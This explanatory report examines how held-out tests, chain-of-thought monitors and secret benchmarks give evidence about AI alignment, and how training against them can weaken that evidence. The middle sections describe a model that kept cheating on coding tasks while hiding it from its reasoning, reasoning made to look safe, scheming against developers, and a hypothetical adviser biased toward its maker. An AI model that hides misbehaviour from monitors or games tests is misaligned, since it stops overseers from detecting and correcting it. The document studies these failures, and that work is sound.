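The new arguments are essential. Developers can't learn anything about spillover from a panel's marks for old essays, because training the system doesn't change those essays.

A falling likelihood ratio can mean two things. Suppose a panel marks arguments out of 100 and passes those that get at least 60. At first, good arguments average 70 and bad ones 50, and in each group the marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

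| Situation | Pass mark | Good arguments that pass | Bad arguments that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| All marks rise by 10 | 60 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 |
| All marks rise by 10, and examiners raise the pass mark | 70 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Only bad arguments' marks rise by 10 | 60 | 84% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Only bad arguments' marks rise by 10, and examiners raise the pass mark | 70 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 |

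If the system's new style raises the panel's marks by the same amount for every argument, a higher pass mark fully restores the test. If the style raises marks only for bad arguments, a higher pass mark also rejects half the good ones. The average mark rises in both cases, so the examiners can't tell which has happened unless they know which arguments are good.

Researchers tried a version of this measurement in July 2026 with one small model and one coding task. Detectors they had left out of training sometimes got worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad, and sometimes got better.

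Results for one pair of proxies may not hold for another. Six proxies give thirty combinations of one to train on and one to hold out, before counting training on several at once. In a coding task, researchers can at least check which programs really work. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* points out that philosophy is the typical example of a field without an agreed method for reaching the right conclusion.

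Asking experts which arguments are good doesn't solve the problem, because the held-out proxy may itself be an expert's opinion. Experts may also disagree. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by chance.

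Known bad arguments are easier to find than known good ones, because one clear mistake shows that an argument fails, while an argument that looks sound today may later meet a decisive objection. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a batch of LMCA critiques in which an expert gave 100 critiques a mark of 0.1 or less. Before and after training, examiners could have the system rewrite these as persuasively as it can without repairing the flaws, then ask new experts to mark the results. If the experts accept 16% of the rewritten critiques at first, chance would typically move that figure by about 5 points between the two rounds, so a rise to 40% would be clear evidence that bad arguments had become more convincing. The examiners would also need to measure how acceptance of good arguments had changed, since bad arguments give only half of the likelihood ratio.

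Flaws that examiners plant may also be easier to catch than flaws that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with Wen and colleagues' own reward. The unusual training that Chandna and colleagues criticised may have contributed to that result. Even so, a panel that spots every mistake examiners planted could miss the ones a system has learned to make convincing.

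## What to do when a held-out test reports a failure

When a system fails a test held out of training, the developer's response affects how strong the evidence from the next pass is. Suppose a company has built an AI adviser for governments, and outside examiners give it 200 pairs of bad arguments. In one pair, the first argument is that the company's AI systems have never hurt anyone, so stricter safety checks would achieve nothing. The second is the same argument about a dam. The adviser accepts the first and rejects the second. Over the whole test, it accepts 41% of the bad arguments that favour its developer and 12% of the others, so it fails.

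### Four responses

The company could discard the adviser and start again from an unrelated idea, as the developers do in MacDermott's example. The test has not influenced the new system, so a pass is as strong evidence as before, provided the new idea is unrelated to the old one. If the adviser picked up its bias from the company's press releases and the next system trains on them too, that system will probably have the same bias and get another chance to pass by luck.

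The company could also look for the cause in evidence other than the test. An engineer might read the ratings used in training and find that employees supplied many of them and marked criticism of the company as unhelpful. The company could then replace those ratings and retrain. Some information from the test would still leak into training, since nobody would have looked at the ratings without the failure, but the ratings were worth fixing even if the adviser had passed. The company can then predict what else the repair should change. If the ratings caused the bias, the new adviser should stop overrating the company's products when customers ask what to buy. The company would have reason to doubt a pass on the hidden test if the adviser still overrated them.

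A quicker response is to adjust the training recipe until the score passes, for instance by adding philosophy essays or giving customer ratings less weight. The company doesn't need to know why a change works. One change might remove the bias, while another might teach the adviser to reject every argument that mentions the company, good or bad. The second adviser would also pass, because the test contains only bad arguments.

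Finally, the company could train on the 200 pairs and retire the test. The adviser might become impartial or just learn to spot the pairs. The company needs a different test to find out which, and it should stop quoting the old score.

In each case, suppose that the company stops at the first attempt that passes and that attempts are independent. Let r be the chance that an attempt removes the bias and passes, and c the chance that it leaves the bias in place but passes. The share of passing systems without the bias is r/(r + c). The first row below uses MacDermott's figures, and the other rows use hypothetical ones.

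| Response | Bias gone, passes (r) | Bias remains, passes (c) | Average attempts | Passing systems without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from an unrelated idea | 9% | 9% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Repair a cause found by other evidence | 45% | 5% | 2 | 90% |
| Adjust until the score passes | 2% | 8% | 10 | 20% |
| Train on the test | 20% | 80% | 1 | 20% |

The row for repair is for a company that finds the true cause half the time. If it found the cause only one time in ten, repair would do no better than starting again. Adjusting takes the most attempts, but it may still be the quickest way to get a pass, because each attempt might take days while a new system might take months. Training on the test gives a pass every time, so a company that does this has to retire the test.

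In practice these responses are hard to separate. A team testing its sixth theory about the cause is close to adjusting until something works. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who suggests scrutinizing models in proportion to the number of rounds of fine-tuning they have had, just as statisticians demand stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. The company could follow this advice by raising the pass mark after each failure.

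### The debate over training on more proxies

The essay's author tentatively favours putting more proxies into training. Developers already train on proxies such as people's ratings, and the author thinks the resulting systems are mostly helpful and honest, despite faults such as overselling unfinished work. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, is quoted in the essay arguing that there is no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but not on its internal activity. He thinks the choice depends on facts that nobody knows yet. The essay's author hopes that if developers train on several strong and varied proxies, it will be easier for a system to become good than to fool them all.

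The author would also rather identify the principle the system has broken and train it to reason from that principle than penalise it each time a detector catches it. For example, the company might teach its adviser to ask whether it would accept the same argument about a dam. This seems less likely to produce a hidden bias than penalising the adviser for each bad argument it accepts. But the company took the principle from a failure on the test, so a later pass on that test would still be weaker evidence than a pass the first time would have been.

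The essay also gives the opposing case, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made in 2022. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI found something like this when it trained a model on coding tasks and penalised cheating that showed up in its chain of thought. The model kept cheating but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning. The essay notes that the monitor checking this reasoning was easier to fool because it couldn't see the finished code.

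One commenter on the essay argued that developers need a held-out measure to know whether they have made good behaviour more likely than hidden misbehaviour, and should give it up only in an emergency. The author had asked for detailed stories of how training on proxies could produce problems that are hard to detect. The commenter thought this request reversed the burden of proof, because the obvious story is that the problem remains and the proxy no longer shows it. The author agreed that the request had been too vague, but still thought that some training methods have no strong tendency to produce concealment.

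Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set a stricter condition. He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on chains of thought. He wants developers to keep some test of what the model is really thinking, and to train neither on it nor on "anything remotely similar to it". He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate and would like several such tests. If the adviser's company followed his rule, it couldn't train on other paired arguments about itself, and perhaps not on lessons in impartiality either. The author replied that it may be hard to get good behaviour in the most important situations if developers never train on anything like them.

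Kokotajlo's condition is also hard to satisfy by accident. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training only on a model's outputs can make its reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning. The company might therefore train only on the adviser's verdicts and still get written reasoning that looks impartial but hides the bias. Nobody has a good measure of how similar is too similar, and the mixed results of the July 2026 coding experiment don't provide one.

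The essay's author also doubts that alignment needs a held-out measure as much as ordinary machine learning does. Parents don't usually leave part of a child's behaviour untaught to check whether the rest of the upbringing worked. The author admits that the argument isn't clean and that perhaps parents should do this more, but it does suggest that people can produce good behaviour without a holdout. However, parents seldom have to prove to a stranger that their child is trustworthy, and they know a great deal about how children usually turn out. A government choosing an adviser needs evidence and has no such experience to rely on. The author suggests that developers can also judge how likely a training setup is to teach concealment by thinking it through, but concedes that this isn't rigorous and that people's intuitions about training are often poor.

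The two sides also disagree about minor faults. The author is keener to train away sloppy work and cheating than *scheming*, where a system secretly works against its developers, and thinks that developers who catch a system scheming should probably not release it. A commenter replied that training against everyday faults was the main worry, because developers could gradually lose the evidence they would need to recognise real scheming. The adviser's bias might be a harmless side effect of customer-service training, or the adviser might be trying to weaken regulation of its developer. If the company assumes the bias is harmless and trains on the test, it will find it harder to notice if the adviser is scheming.

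### Rules that limit the pressure

Examiners could allow each developer only a few tests a year, which limits both the chances of passing by luck and what developers can learn about the test. The competitions run by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, show how quickly uses of a test can add up. In each puzzle, a system has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that four competitions had produced about 10,000 scores from the same 100 private puzzles. Even for systems fixed in advance, the margin of error for that many scores on 100 questions is about 25 points. The paper proposes separate hidden sets for interim and final scores, much like Kaggle's public and private questions. Under a strict limit, however, developers find faults late, and a good system that fails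 by bad luck may have to wait months for another chance.

Reporting only pass or fail reveals less than a score, much as the Ladder withholds new scores until a submission beats the previous best. But an adviser that fails by one question gets the same result as one that accepts every argument in its developer's favour, so the developer may discard a system that was nearly good enough. The developer also can't tell whether the adviser is biased or just bad at judging arguments. Examiners could keep the full scores private and publish them when they retire the test.

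A sealed set that examiners open only once gives the best protection against repeated use, but they can't use it again to check a repaired system. In another of Millidge's proposals, developers keep some data or tools that they never train against, and abort the whole process if any of them detects a problem. The more tests they use, the more good systems they discard. Suppose there are five independent tests, and each fails half of the bad systems and 10% of the good ones. Together they stop 97% of the bad systems but also 41% of the good ones. A system that passes all five is about 19 times as likely to pass if it is good as if it is bad. If the tests shared a weakness, they would stop far fewer bad systems.

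It also helps to fix the pass mark and the response before anyone sees a result. The company might promise to return to the version from before the customer ratings if its adviser accepts over 10 points more of the arguments in the company's favour. That would make it harder to decide afterwards that 14 points is close enough. ARC Prize similarly accepts a score for an entry it verifies only if the public and hidden results are close enough. The allowed gap is 10 points for the first version of its test, 3 for the second and 15 for the third, because the difference in difficulty between the public and hidden puzzles varies by version.

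A fixed rule, such as discarding any system that scores below a threshold, can do harm when the test is wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. A company committed to such a rule might have discarded a good system. The rule needs an exception for faulty questions, and someone with no stake in the result should decide which questions are faulty, preferably before seeing how any system answered them.

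### Who keeps the test

Developers may break their own rules without noticing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed Claude models' reasoning to the training signal more than once. One error affected several models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process when it found an earlier error, which had also affected Opus 4.6.

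Outside examiners can withhold test questions from a developer, but not a chain of thought, because the developer's own software produces it throughout training. They can only check that it isn't used in the training signal.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, keeps two hidden sets of puzzles. It uses the private set in competitions and gives only a few trusted people access to it. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' computers. The companies must agree not to retain them, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time and releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, and it can remove the results of anyone who cheats and ban them from future tests.

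Testing on hidden puzzles has exposed at least one misleading score. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the 2020 competition winner solved 39% of the public evaluation puzzles but only 17% of the hidden, semi-private ones. The public puzzles were easier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since three ordinary language models dropped by only 3.5 to 7 points. A newer entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set.

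Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that a model can overfit even a private test set if the public puzzles are similar enough. The examiners gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning the test or any colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the public puzzles do. It had evidently learned a lot about this kind of puzzle, but Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the score. An adviser trained on hundreds of published pairs about companies and dams could overfit a held-out test in the same way.

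OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath's original 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch later added a harder group, Tier 4, and withheld 20 of its 48 private problems entirely. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and those for GPT-5.2 Pro from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

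| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

If access to the solutions had helped a lot, the models should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. On Tier 4 they did worse, perhaps because the withheld problems happened to be easier. Epoch says neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the withheld sets are small. With 237 known solutions and 53 withheld ones in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with no advantage or one of more than 20 points.

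The result can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores for some models differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. An independent examiner can at least test every company's model in the same way.

But Epoch wasn't fully independent of OpenAI. It needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had funded the problems, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know who the funder was. Secrecy may also have made errors harder to find, since outsiders could check only the 12 public problems. And secrecy couldn't stop models from using answers that were already public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

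### How much a pass should count

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it wants the adviser to do. Suppose that relying on a trustworthy adviser brings a benefit of 1, relying on an untrustworthy one does harm of L, and using no adviser counts as 0. Relying on an adviser that has passed is worthwhile if the odds that it is trustworthy are greater than L. By the odds formula, that requires

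likelihood ratio > L / (base-rate odds)

If 10% of candidates are trustworthy, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9. Suppose an adviser only lists objections for officials to check, so it can't do much damage and L is 1. The ratio then has to exceed 9, and MacDermott's test would only just break even. If the adviser instead decides how much weight the budget gives to future people, and L is 9, the ratio has to exceed 81. Two independent tests like MacDermott's would only just reach that.

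The government also needs to know what happened before the pass, since the same score is much stronger evidence after a repair than after repeated adjustment. The company should supply a record of every failure and what it changed in response, which the government can compare with the examiners' own log. If the company can't, the government should assume that the pass is at least partly due to adjustment. It should also give little weight to a company's unchecked promise that it held a test out, since errors like Anthropic's can go unnoticed even when the company means to keep its promise.

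A pass applies most directly to the version the examiners tested. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (the instructions and software around a model) raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged. A ministry might connect its adviser to the department's files and tell it to support government policy. An adviser that judged arguments fairly in the examiners' test might not do so after these changes, so the examiners should test it as the ministry will use it.

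Passes also go out of date when developers release new models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could judge whether current alignment methods will still work on models three, six and twelve months ahead. These evaluators would need access to very sensitive systems and expertise comparable to senior alignment researchers', so few governments could do this themselves. Until someone does, the government should ask for a new test whenever the company replaces the model behind its adviser, even though each test uses up a little more of the hidden set.
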